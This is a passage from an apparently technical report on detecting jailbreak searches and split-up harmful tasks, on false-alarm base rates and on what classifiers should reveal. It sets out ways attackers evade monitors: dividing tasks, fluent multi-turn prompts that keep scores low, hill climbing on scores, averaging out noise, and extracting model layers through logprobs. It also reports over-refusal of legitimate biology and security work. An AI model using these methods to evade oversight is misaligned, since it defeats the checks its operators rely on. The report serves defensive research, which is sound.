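| Sun and colleagues | Two encodings and a verdict for each request | A request | A tenth of a set of 3.62 million requests | Over 76% | Under 0.2% of requests |
| Isak and Dressman | The components of forbidden tasks that a user has obtained | A user | 336 scenarios | 75.0% | About 4% of harmless scenarios, if half were attacks |
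| Azarafrooz | Up to 50 unusual messages | A series of sessions with one agent | 54 synthetic scenarios, in two versions | 96% and 73% | 3 of 28 harmless scenarios |
| Lee | Timing, refusals, safety scores and account history | One user's session | Simulated sessions | 99.3% | 1% of harmless sessions |

Sun and colleagues tested split-up tasks, as did Isak and Dressman. Azarafrooz tested 26 kinds of attack that extend over several sessions, most of which also divide or disguise a task. Lee included jailbreakers among the simulated attackers, but the data describe their behaviour and contain no prompts. None of the four studies tested whether near-threshold scores reveal an attacker's search before it succeeds.

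### Recognising a common aim

The requests in a split-up task may have almost no words or topics in common. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to give them similar encodings anyway. For each harmful request *i* in a batch of training examples, the training reduces

loss = −average over *p* of ln [e^(zᵢ·zₚ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zᵢ·zⱼ/T)]

where z is a request's encoding, *p* stands for each other request that belongs to the same harmful task, and *j* runs over every other request in the batch. The product zᵢ·zₚ measures how similar two encodings are, and T is a constant.

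Suppose T is 0.1 and the batch contains one partner for request *i* and three harmless requests, each with a similarity of 0.2 to *i*. If the partner's similarity to *i* is 0.3, the loss is 0.74. If training raises it to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.007. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful ones but doesn't pull them towards each other. A version that also pulled together the parts of harmless tasks performed much worse.

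A second encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, measures ordinary similarity of meaning. If a new request means nearly the same as an earlier one, the system copies the earlier verdict. This stops a common innocent question from looking like a coordinated attack, but a wrong verdict can also repeat for everyone who asks the same thing. Otherwise, the system blocks the request if its encoding from the trained encoder is close enough to that of any earlier request.

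The first request in a split-up task usually passes because there are no earlier requests to match it with. In one test, a system that required one earlier match caught 77% of the tasks and made its first block at request 2.65 on average. Requiring two matches lowered the share caught to 73% and delayed the first block to request 3.40. Requiring three lowered the share to 51% and delayed the first block to request 4.11.

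The false positive rate of under 0.2% is for single requests, so it is not directly comparable with Brown and colleagues' 2.35–3.09%. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would flag about 2% of harmless ten-request conversations at least once.

Failed attempts helped this system too. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without the defence and about 9% of the time with it. Sun and colleagues note that the attacker's many failures entered the store, giving later requests more entries to match. Attackers with full knowledge of the system reached a success rate of 18%, but allowing them more attempts made little difference. The failures came from attempts to complete tasks split into parts, so the result may not fully apply to a search that rewords one request.

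An attacker could also try to harm other users by filling the shared store with entries that innocent requests would match. In a test of this attack, the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2% per request.

### Components instead of requests

Isak and Dressman record what a user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. For a fraudulent login page, for example, the list might include a form that collects passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After every session, a language model reads only the AI's replies and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The user's inventory contains every component that has appeared in any session:

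(1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

This user has two of the three components. The system flags a user whose inventory covers a large enough share of any list. Harmless sessions and repetitions don't change the inventory, so they can't dilute the evidence the way they would dilute an average.

In the same test, the inventory caught 75.0% of the attacks, while judging one session at a time caught 44.6%. A third method, which gave a language model the 20 most suspicious messages across all of a user's sessions, caught 72.0%. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, the inventory caught only about five more than this simpler method.

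The inventory is poorly suited to detecting a search for a jailbreak. A refused request produces no component, so hundreds of failed attempts would leave the inventory empty until one succeeded. It also covers only a single user ID.

### Fifty messages instead of the whole log

Azarafrooz compared storing every message for a language model with a long memory to read against storing at most 50 messages. The smaller store keeps a message only if it is more unusual for the agent's job than 90% of a set of acceptable examples. Each message is weighted by how far it exceeds that level, so an odd message can stay in the store without being suspicious enough for a verdict. When the store is full, it merges similar entries.

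The same language model judged every scenario in three ways. In the second version of the scenarios, the attack sessions looked more innocent when judged one at a time.

| What the model reads | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, second version | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| Every message in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
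| The stored messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The model did worse with the whole log than with the selection, even though the longest log filled only about 15% of its context window. The whole log contained the evidence, but it was surrounded by a large amount of ordinary traffic.

With only 26 attacks, these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 54% to 86% for 19 of 26, and 32% to 68% for 13 of 26. Azarafrooz advises readers to treat the numbers as directional. The model also judged the stored messages after each scenario had ended, so the test doesn't show whether an alarm would have come in time.

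### Behaviour and unreliable labels

Lee's detector uses behaviour instead of text. It combines request timing, the number of refusals and safety scores with the account's activity over the past seven days and running totals, such as how much of a subject area the account's questions have covered. It also counts how many accounts share an IP address or device, but it uses these counts to judge one user's session and does not identify the whole group of accounts.

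Because the users were simulated, Lee knew which were attackers. A real operator has to rely on suspensions and investigations, which come late, miss some attackers and accuse some innocent people. Lee measured the detector against both the true labels and the kind an operator would have, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.03 on the true labels, since about 3% of the sessions came from attackers.

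The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the labels an operator would normally have. An operator that tested an alarm for jailbreak searches against its own records could similarly reject a good alarm because the records were wrong.

The detector also had to classify attackers by type. When it assigned each session to the most probable category, it almost never assigned "jailbreak", because nearly all sessions were harmless. Its F1 score for jailbreakers, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of attackers caught, was 0.006. Using a separate threshold for each category raised the score to 0.83.

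The average number of requests per session over the past week was the most important signal, and peak safety scores mattered less. However, the simulation contained the patterns that the detector learned to find, and real attackers may behave differently. Lee calls the results measured against the true labels an optimistic ceiling.

### What the operator must keep

These methods need very different records. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores extracts of conversations, with their scores and session numbers, for the second model to read. This store grows with the number of clusters, and the paper gives no time limit for deleting entries. Azarafrooz's store has only 50 slots, but each can hold up to five original messages.

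Sun and colleagues store no user identities and compare encodings of requests instead of their text. An encoding still contains information about what someone asked, and they argue that keeping such data indefinitely would violate privacy principles and use up the available space. One graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about six million requests. At 1,000 requests per second, the rate in one of their tests, the card would fill up in 100 minutes.

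Merging similar requests makes the memory last longer. The system worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of all requests, even when the parts of each harmful task arrived as far apart as possible. Performance dropped noticeably with room for 15% and severely with room for 10%.

Isak and Dressman's inventory is tiny but permanent, which could be unfair to regular customers. A web developer may have honest reasons to ask for a login form, an email template and hosting instructions. Suppose each of the three has an independent one-in-200 chance of appearing in any session. After 400 sessions, the inventory has a 65% chance of containing all three. Letting old entries expire would reduce this risk, but it would also delete the record of the early parts of a slow attack.

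Checking whether an alarm was right can require keeping data for longer than raising it does. Apart from its running totals, Lee's detector looks back only seven days, but Lee assumes that investigators typically take 14 to 90 days to confirm an attacker. Anthropic stores some business customers' prompts and replies for 30 days, as described in the first section, so this period would often end before such an investigation did. An operator could delete the text but keep the scores and timing for longer.

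Scores could also help an operator choose which requests to store. If 1% of requests fall in the near-threshold band and the operator stores only those, the graphics card that was full after 100 minutes would take about a week to fill. This would preserve part of a search near the threshold, but it would discard most split-up tasks, because their requests rarely score that high.

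## How many innocent users are flagged, and which attacks are missed?

When attackers are a tiny share of users, most alarms can be false even if the system flags only a small fraction of honest accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people searching for a way past its classifier. If the system flags 90% of these attackers and 0.1% of the honest accounts each month, it produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 is correct.

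An attacker is 900 times as likely as an honest user to set off an alarm, but honest users outnumber attackers by about 100,000 to one, so flagged accounts still include 111 honest users for every attacker. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0009% per account per month, or one honest account in 111,000. Brown and colleagues' hardest test was far easier because it had only 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

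### What a second check can do

The operator can send each alarm to a second check, such as a language model or an investigator who reads the account's queries. In the table, this check is assumed to confirm 90% of the correct alarms.

| Share of false alarms that the second check confirms | False alarms left | Correct alarms left | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
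| 10% | 1,000 | 81 | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | 81 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 81 | 89% |

A good second check reduces false alarms from 10,000 to 100 but misses nine more attackers. However, it may make the same mistakes as the first check. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms are about toxicology students, and the second check confirms half of those and 1% of the rest. That would leave 1,080 false alarms instead of 100, and the share of alarms that are correct would drop from 45% to 7%.

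Checking each of the 10,090 alarms for ten minutes would also take about 1,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for ten or eleven investigators. Still, the first alarm narrows 10 million accounts to about 10,000 that include 90 of the 100 attackers, which is useful for deciding which accounts to examine but not which to suspend.

The number of honest accounts that trigger a false alarm over a year depends on whether the same accounts do so every month. If false alarms occur at random, about 119,000 honest accounts trigger at least one. If the same biologists and security staff trigger one every month, the total is only about 10,000 accounts, with 12 false alarms each.

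### Proving that a false positive rate is low

A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to verify. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens AI agents' plans for biological research. The system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but at 95% confidence its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.03% per plan. Showing that an alarm's false positive rate is below 0.1% per account would take about 3,000 honest accounts with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.0009% would take about 330,000.

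Those figures also apply to real use only if the test cases resemble it. The 288 plans followed fixed templates, and the researchers found and corrected two ways other phrasing could cause a wrongful refusal.

Samples assumed to be innocent can contain attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If a researcher had treated the whole sample as innocent, a detector that flagged only those 54 jailbreaks would have appeared to have a false positive rate of 0.27% per prompt.

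### Honest people near the threshold

Biologists' ordinary work can resemble a weapons project. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Even after Fable 5's August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model, so professional biologists can expect to be blocked regularly.

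Classifiers also flag innocent students and test-takers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, apparently because of its safeguards.

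A second check can't clear users just because they are scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

Security staff use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague help with 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making a system harder to attack. It was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for the rest.

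Models refused requests more often when the user said the work was authorised (21.8%) than when the user didn't (11.6%). When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove that statement, the refusal rate for the same tasks dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, since a model sometimes answers a request it refused before. An honest defender who responds to a refusal by explaining who they are may therefore get another refusal, and then try again.

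Those were refusals by older models, not flags from a classifier, so the rates may not apply to current systems. But some harmless programming requests are still flagged. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, models disagreed over a request for ordinary code that used Rust's "unsafe" feature. In June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to block a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity, though the company reports fewer unintended blocks than at Fable 5's launch.

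Content moderators have to submit the texts that a classifier is meant to catch. There is little published data on how often this gets them blocked, but *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports a similar problem in which Claude Sonnet 5 refused to rate two results that another model had produced.

Fable 5 also classified four of that benchmark's harmless prompts as forbidden cybersecurity content. Models answered some of the prompts they had refused when the researchers tried again, but answered others only after the researchers added that the content was fictitious. Those retries could look to an operator like attempts to get past the classifier.

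Safety testers also carry out such searches, with permission. Anthropic, for instance, has a programme through which security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. Suppose the service with 100 attackers also has 1,000 testers, and both the alarm and the second check flag testers at the same rate as attackers. If the second check confirms only 1% of the other false alarms, the remaining alarms would be about 810 testers, 81 attackers and 100 other honest users, so only 8% would be about attackers. The queries alone may not distinguish testers from attackers, so the operator needs to know which accounts belong to testers.

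Safeguards can also affect honest users whose questions are unrelated to dangerous work. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed more than half of a set of harmless technical questions, including one about the strength of steel. An answer failed if it lacked the expected numbers. The answers often had correct pictures but shortened text, which suggests that a filter altered the text after the model wrote it.

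*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chatbots, found that 26 of 170 complaints were about excessive refusals or blocks on creative work. The researchers treat such counts as a rough guide to what bothers users, not as a measure of how often these problems occur.

A single block is weak evidence against a user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no handover to a weaker model, so up to one in 20 did. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a handover, 64% of customers would have at least one within 20 sessions.

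### Rewording is normal

People often send several versions of a request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again with a correction or more detail, and in another 4.8% the user repeated the same prompt. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were new attempts with a correction or more detail. A detector that treated every new attempt as suspicious would flag nearly a third of messages.

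Those figures don't separate attempts that followed a refusal from attempts that followed an unhelpful answer. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study in which people reported on their own conversations, found that 61.5% of conversations included a follow-up. Users said 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up had failed, compared with 12.0% of those with a single exchange. So a long series of attempts is often a sign that the system isn't giving an honest user what they need.

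Some AI agents also retry after a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested what agents do when a search tool refuses to return results. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5's searches per question rose from 2.2 to 4.3 when the tool refused, while Opus 5.5's stayed at 2.3. These refusals were unrelated to safety, but an agent blocked by a classifier might react the same way, and it could send rewordings much faster than a person.

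Honest users who reword a blocked request can outnumber attackers. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks one account in 1,000 each month, and a quarter of those users reword the request several times. On the service with 10 million accounts, 2,500 honest users would do this each month, or 25 for every attacker. If a better classifier cut wrongful blocks by 85%, that number would fall to 375. Improving the classifier can therefore reduce false alarms even if the operator doesn't change the alarm.

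The operator also has to decide how long an old flag should count against someone. In *The Violation State* (2026), a system refused 116 of 120 image requests in conversations that contained an earlier violation of its rules, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup. The same image requests succeeded all 40 times in conversations without a violation. With a running sum like CUSUM, an old flag counts for less over time if later scores are low, because low scores bring the sum back down.

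### Attacks without a visible search

The 90% detection rate in the opening example applies to attackers who search for a working prompt on the service itself. An attacker who develops the prompt on another model makes the failed attempts there, as with the home-made image classifiers described earlier. If the finished prompt needs a few adjustments on the service, those could still leave a short trace in the scores.

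Attackers can also use prompts that other people have found. Piet and colleagues studied archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks in 2023 and voted on how well they worked. They collected 76 prompts that users could combine with almost any forbidden request. Someone who copies such a prompt doesn't have to search for one that works, but many people may send the same text. A system that compares queries across all accounts could detect the prompt after its first uses, even though no single account looks suspicious.

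Some requests are so fluent that they never score high. Pratap and colleagues tested a filter that flags text a language model finds improbable. The filter works against jailbreaks containing strings of nonsense, but it raised no alarm in 3,000 trials with ordinary-looking prompts, and 346 of those trials ended in a successful jailbreak. Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, as described earlier, can also keep scores low.

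### An audit of 6,000 conversations

Pratap and colleagues also tested CUSUM on multi-turn attacks. They ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each of six openly available models. A classifier judged whether each conversation had ended in a jailbreak, and people checked some of the results. The table also shows how often 100 single-turn attacks succeeded against the models with no defence in place.

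| Model | Single-turn attacks that succeeded | Four-turn conversations that ended in a jailbreak | Four-turn conversations that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12.1%) and missed the other 2,220. It also raised an alarm in 523 of the 3,474 conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak, which Pratap and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 15.1% per conversation.

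The other conversations were apparently failed attacks, so that rate doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag innocent users. An early warning should also flag failed attacks. When those flags are counted as correct, the monitor detected 829 of 6,000 attacks (13.8%), which is still poor. It was also slightly more likely to flag failed attacks than successful ones, so its flags didn't help identify the most dangerous conversations.

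CUSUM works only if the evidence rises on average once an attack begins and falls for honest users. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not rise on average during the attacks. The turns were polite and looked harmless, so their scores stayed in the normal range and the sum never built up.

The monitor's scoring method may explain part of the failure. It scored half of the conversations by looking for keywords, which fluent wording easily avoids, and the other half with a language model. Pratap and colleagues give only the combined detection rate, and they call separate results for each scorer the most important next measurement. Four turns also leave little time for evidence to accumulate. An earlier study of conversation monitoring reported stopping 93% of attacks on its own test set, but Pratap and colleagues say the individual parts of each task looked more suspicious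 there.

Pratap and colleagues used ready-made attacks, taking most of the prompts from more than 40 public sources, and did not adapt them to the monitor. No attacker tried one version after another and learned from the results, so the audit doesn't test whether CUSUM can detect an iterative search. It is still good evidence that a monitor that adds up scores within a conversation can miss attacks that don't need such a search.

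Such attacks make the alarm in the opening example less useful. Suppose 60 of the 100 attackers arrive with finished prompts, and the alarm detects 12% of them and 90% of the other 40. It would then catch about 43 attackers instead of 90, and still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

### Detectors that age

A detector that works well when new can miss more attacks as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent prompts dated between February and December 2023. They used votes on JailbreakChat to estimate which prompts were popular each day. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

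The loss might be larger today. The 76 prompts from JailbreakChat account for about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, so the detector had often seen nearly the same text before. Piet and colleagues also left out jailbreaks that take several turns and attackers who adapt to the detector.

The detector's confidence in its verdicts on jailbreaks declined gradually over the ten months. If scores fall this way, copies of a shared prompt can land in the near-threshold band even if no sender is searching for a way past the classifier. An operator who sees similar prompts from many accounts moving into the band could take this as a sign that a new jailbreak is spreading and that the classifier needs retraining.

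In this test, Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, using its own verdicts on new prompts as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per prompt, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same share as when people supplied the labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%. The method needed a full month of human labels to start with. After only one week of them, the detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

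Retraining the detector only on the prompts nearest the threshold did not help. When it was retrained on the half of the data with the least certain scores, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 98.0% without retraining and 99.8% when retrained on all the data. The detector's own labels are probably least reliable for uncertain cases, so an operator that wants to learn from near-threshold prompts may need people to label them.

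Retraining did little against kinds of attack missing from the data. Piet and colleagues tested two automated methods that produce unusual text, and the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful replies. They built a second monitor that ignores how a prompt looks. When a prompt draws a harmful reply, this monitor replaces the forbidden request in it with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks, but it cannot warn of the first successful attack because it reacts only after a harmful reply.

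## What should a system reveal about its scores and refusals?

Designers of face recognition systems faced this question more than 20 years ago. Such a system stores a compact record of a person's photograph, called a template. It compares each new photograph with the template and returns a match score. A high score means the two photographs probably show the same person. Several vendors claimed that nobody could recreate a face from its template.

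*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) explains how the returned scores undermined that claim. In *hill climbing*, which Soutar, Gilroy and Stoianov described in 1999, an attacker starts with an arbitrary face, makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. The picture gradually comes to look like the person in the template. In 2001 the BioAPI Consortium, which wrote a specification for biometric software, recommended returning only rounded scores. Most small changes would then leave the score the same, so the attacker wouldn't know which ones helped.

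Rounding a score hides small changes unless they move it past a point where the rounded value changes. If a system rounds to one decimal, an attacker who raises the true score from 0.71 to 0.72 sees no difference, but one who raises it from 0.749 to 0.751 sees the returned score change from 0.7 to 0.8. Adler's program brought each picture's score to such a point before testing changes to the picture.

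Adler ran the program on five faces at three levels of rounding. Each run made 135,000 comparisons and took about two hours on an ordinary computer. For a typical face, the confidence that the picture showed the right person rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with almost no rounding, and to 0.978 with the coarsest rounding, where one step could change the confidence by up to 10.6%.

Rounding still made the attack slower and its results worse. Each run took 3,000 rounds of 45 comparisons. Only 15 of the 45 tested changes to the picture, so finding the steps probably tripled the number of comparisons needed. Adler notes that the picture made under the coarsest rounding would not have fooled a system set to accept 1% of impostors.

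Each rounding step works like a decision boundary. A score with one decimal has ten steps, five severity levels have four, and a verdict has one. Monitoring only a near-threshold band below 0.80 could miss an attacker who sees rounded scores and searches around the step at 0.95. A defender who returns rounded scores should therefore look for queries that cluster around any step.

The table lists an operator's main choices, from most to least revealing. Each row adds to the losses in the rows above it.

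| What the system returns | What an attacker loses | What honest users and developers lose |
|---|---|---|
| The full score | Nothing | Nothing |
| A rounded score or severity level | The effect of most small changes | Thresholds between two levels |
| A verdict alone | Signs of which failed attempt came closer | Their own thresholds, and a way to rank cases for review |
| A refusal that doesn't say which component acted | Knowledge of which obstacle to work on | Knowledge of whether to reword the request or report an error |
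| A delayed or silent flag | Knowledge of which query caused the reaction | The chance to correct a mistake promptly |

### Services that return full scores

According to OpenAI's documentation as of August 2026, its free moderation service still returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category, such as violence or self-harm. Developers can also request scores for both the prompt and the reply when they use one of OpenAI's language models.

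Developers have good reasons to want these scores. A children's app and a crime writers' forum need different thresholds, and a moderation team may want to read the highest-scoring posts first. OpenAI recommends that developers use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions. It also warns that developers may need to adjust their thresholds when it upgrades the classifier.

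OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the score at which its flag switches on. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks how to choose a cut-off, and another user suggests that OpenAI return its threshold with each result. Keeping the threshold secret probably does little to stop attackers. The service returns the score and the flag together, so if a category has a fixed threshold, it must lie between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score observed.

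A developer who guards a chatbot with a public moderation service can hide the service's scores from the chatbot's users. However, an attacker who guesses which service the chatbot uses can test prompts against its scores directly. The moderation company then receives the failed attempts and the developer receives only the finished prompt, so the developer may not have the record needed for an early warning.

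### Adding noise to scores

An operator can also keep returning scores but add random noise to them. Early results were encouraging. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 protected image classifiers from black-box attacks without making them less accurate. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reports that noise no larger than that could defend against attacks allowed a million queries. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that adding noise to the input image instead neutralised most query-based attacks.

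Adding noise to scores works well against attackers who take small steps. In the earlier two-feature example, the attacker estimated a slope of 0.393 by comparing two scores. If each score had noise of 0.01, the typical error with the small step would be 0.71, making the estimate useless. With the large step, it would be only 0.014.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in image experiments. The defence's effect depended on the ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's step. When both were 0.01, the natural evolution strategies attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues conclude that the work on small input noise overestimated its effect because it didn't consider attackers who take larger steps. But attackers can't enlarge their steps indefinitely. On ImageNet, increasing the step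 from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the same attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The noise gave uneven protection against attackers who adjusted to it. In tests on two image datasets with a limit of 10,000 queries, Bandit, an attack that estimates gradients, failed about half the time, compared with 2–3% without noise. Square Attack failed only 10–12% of the time. The noise also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures by two to three percentage points.

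An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same input several times and averaging the answers. Averaging ten answers reduces independent noise by a factor of about three, and averaging a hundred reduces it by a factor of ten. In another of Qin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, Square Attack failed 35% of the time with single answers and 17% with averages of ten, under the same limit on total queries. Averaging didn't help the natural evolution strategies attack, because it left too few queries for the search. That attack's failure rate fell only from 76% to 69% even when the limit was ten times as high.

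For early warning, the most useful effect of adding noise to scores may be that an attacker who tries to average it out has to send many copies of the same input, which a similarity detector can find easily. The operator should add the noise only to the score it returns and store the exact one, so that its own evidence stays precise.

### A later test, and scores that mislead on purpose

In October 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* compared several of these defences against attackers limited to 1,000 queries.

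| Defence | Square Attack succeeded, CIFAR-10 | Bandit succeeded, ImageNet | Accuracy lost, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 87% | None |
| Noise added to the picture | 81% | 46% | 0.2 points |
| Noise added to the output | 64% | 76% | 1.7 points |
| Random scaling of the output | 47% | 48% | None |
| Reversed slopes | 43% | 38% | 0.3 points |
| Gradient confusion | 31% | 36% | None |

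The third row is Aithal and Li's boundary defence. In their own tests, it cut the success of score-based attacks on ImageNet to between 0% and 8%. The new test used its own settings for the noise and the attacks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference shows how much a defence's apparent strength can depend on who tests it. The defence in the last row comes from the new paper itself, so that result also needs an outside test.

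Gradient confusion calculates which changes to the picture would help the attacker, then returns slightly false probabilities that point the attacker in a different direction, without changing the top class. It uses no randomness, so the same picture always gets the same answer and an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated answers. Against the more successful of two attacks designed to overcome such defences, gradient confusion held the success rate to 30%, compared with 36% for random scaling and 41% for reversed slopes.

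The false probabilities are a problem for honest users. On ImageNet, the defence changed the probabilities by an average total of 0.58 per picture, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the other methods. In a filter with only two classes, a change of that size could turn a score of 0.60 into 0.89. The paper reports no loss of accuracy because it counts only whether the top class stays the same. Developers who need the score would still get a misleading one, and the rest need only the top class. An operator can usually protect a filter more simply by returning only the verdict.

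### Verdicts and random boundaries

An attacker can use a system's verdicts even when its scores are hidden. Some watermark designers used cryptographic methods so that a detector revealed only one yes-or-no answer. Tondi and colleagues report that this answer was enough for one attack to succeed.

An operator can make verdicts less informative by varying the threshold at random. Adding noise inside the network can have a similar effect, and the analysis in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it helps against both score-based and decision-based attacks.

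Suppose a system draws a new random threshold between 0.75 and 0.85 for each query. It flags a prompt that scores 0.79 on 40% of tries and one that scores 0.81 on 60%. With a fixed threshold of 0.80, an attacker could tell the two prompts apart with one query each. With the random threshold, the attacker would have to repeat either prompt about 65 times to learn, with 95% confidence, which side of 0.80 it is on.

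Randomisation slows an attacker's search but still leaves a boundary to find, made up of the prompts that the system flags exactly half the time. Quiring and colleagues call this a surrogate boundary. They warn that it undermines defences that give arbitrary answers near the classifier's decision boundary, as well as those that combine several classifiers, each built from a random selection of features.

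Random thresholds also let some forbidden prompts through. A fixed threshold of 0.80 would always block a prompt that scores 0.84, but the random threshold lets it through 10% of the time, so an attacker who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. The operator could avoid this by drawing thresholds only between 0.70 and 0.80, but would then block more innocent requests. Either way, a student whose question scores near the threshold might see it blocked on one try and answered on the next, and would learn to keep trying. Tondi and colleagues add that complicated boundaries usually make a detector less accurate and are hard to implement.

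### What language models reveal about their own choices

Providers have also had to decide whether to reveal token probabilities, which, like scores, help attackers find jailbreaks faster. But the best-documented restriction on these probabilities followed a different kind of attack.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that outsiders could work out the internal width of five OpenAI models from their public interfaces, and copy the entire final layer of two small ones for $4 and $12. The cheapest version of the attack combined two features. One, *logprobs*, returned the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. The other, *logit bias*, let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

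The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to the post announcing *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, both companies limited the use of the two features together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack.

The attack was still possible under the restriction, but it took more queries. With the five highest logprobs, it needed a quarter of a query for each internal value it recovered. The best version without logprobs needed 3.7 queries per value, about 15 times as many, and was less precise.

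The paper also considers stronger measures and how they would affect honest developers. Removing logit bias would take away a tool for controlling a model's output, though a list of banned words could replace some of its uses. Adding noise could make the model less useful. A limit on logit-bias queries per prompt would have to cover all users together, since one person can open many accounts. That would require a shared record of everyone's queries, which would create serious privacy risks.

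Google later expanded access for a while. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. But in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message about logprobs being unsupported in previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, though the feature had worked for that user until then. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (J_Kvt) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not, and asks Google whether this was a fault or a decision.

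OpenAI's models also vary in when they return logprobs. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the company had offered none for its reasoning models, starting with o1-preview. Later models returned some when developers turned reasoning off. A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 returned them for ordinary text but not for replies in a required format. In a test posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned 20 logprobs per token, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

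Security may not be the reason for these changes. Either way, developers who used the numbers to judge a model's confidence have to find another method.

It is hard for a provider to predict what a few extra numbers will reveal. For example, *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that 20 logprobs from a single request are enough to identify the number format in which a model calculates, though that detail isn't dangerous in itself.

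### Refusals that look alike

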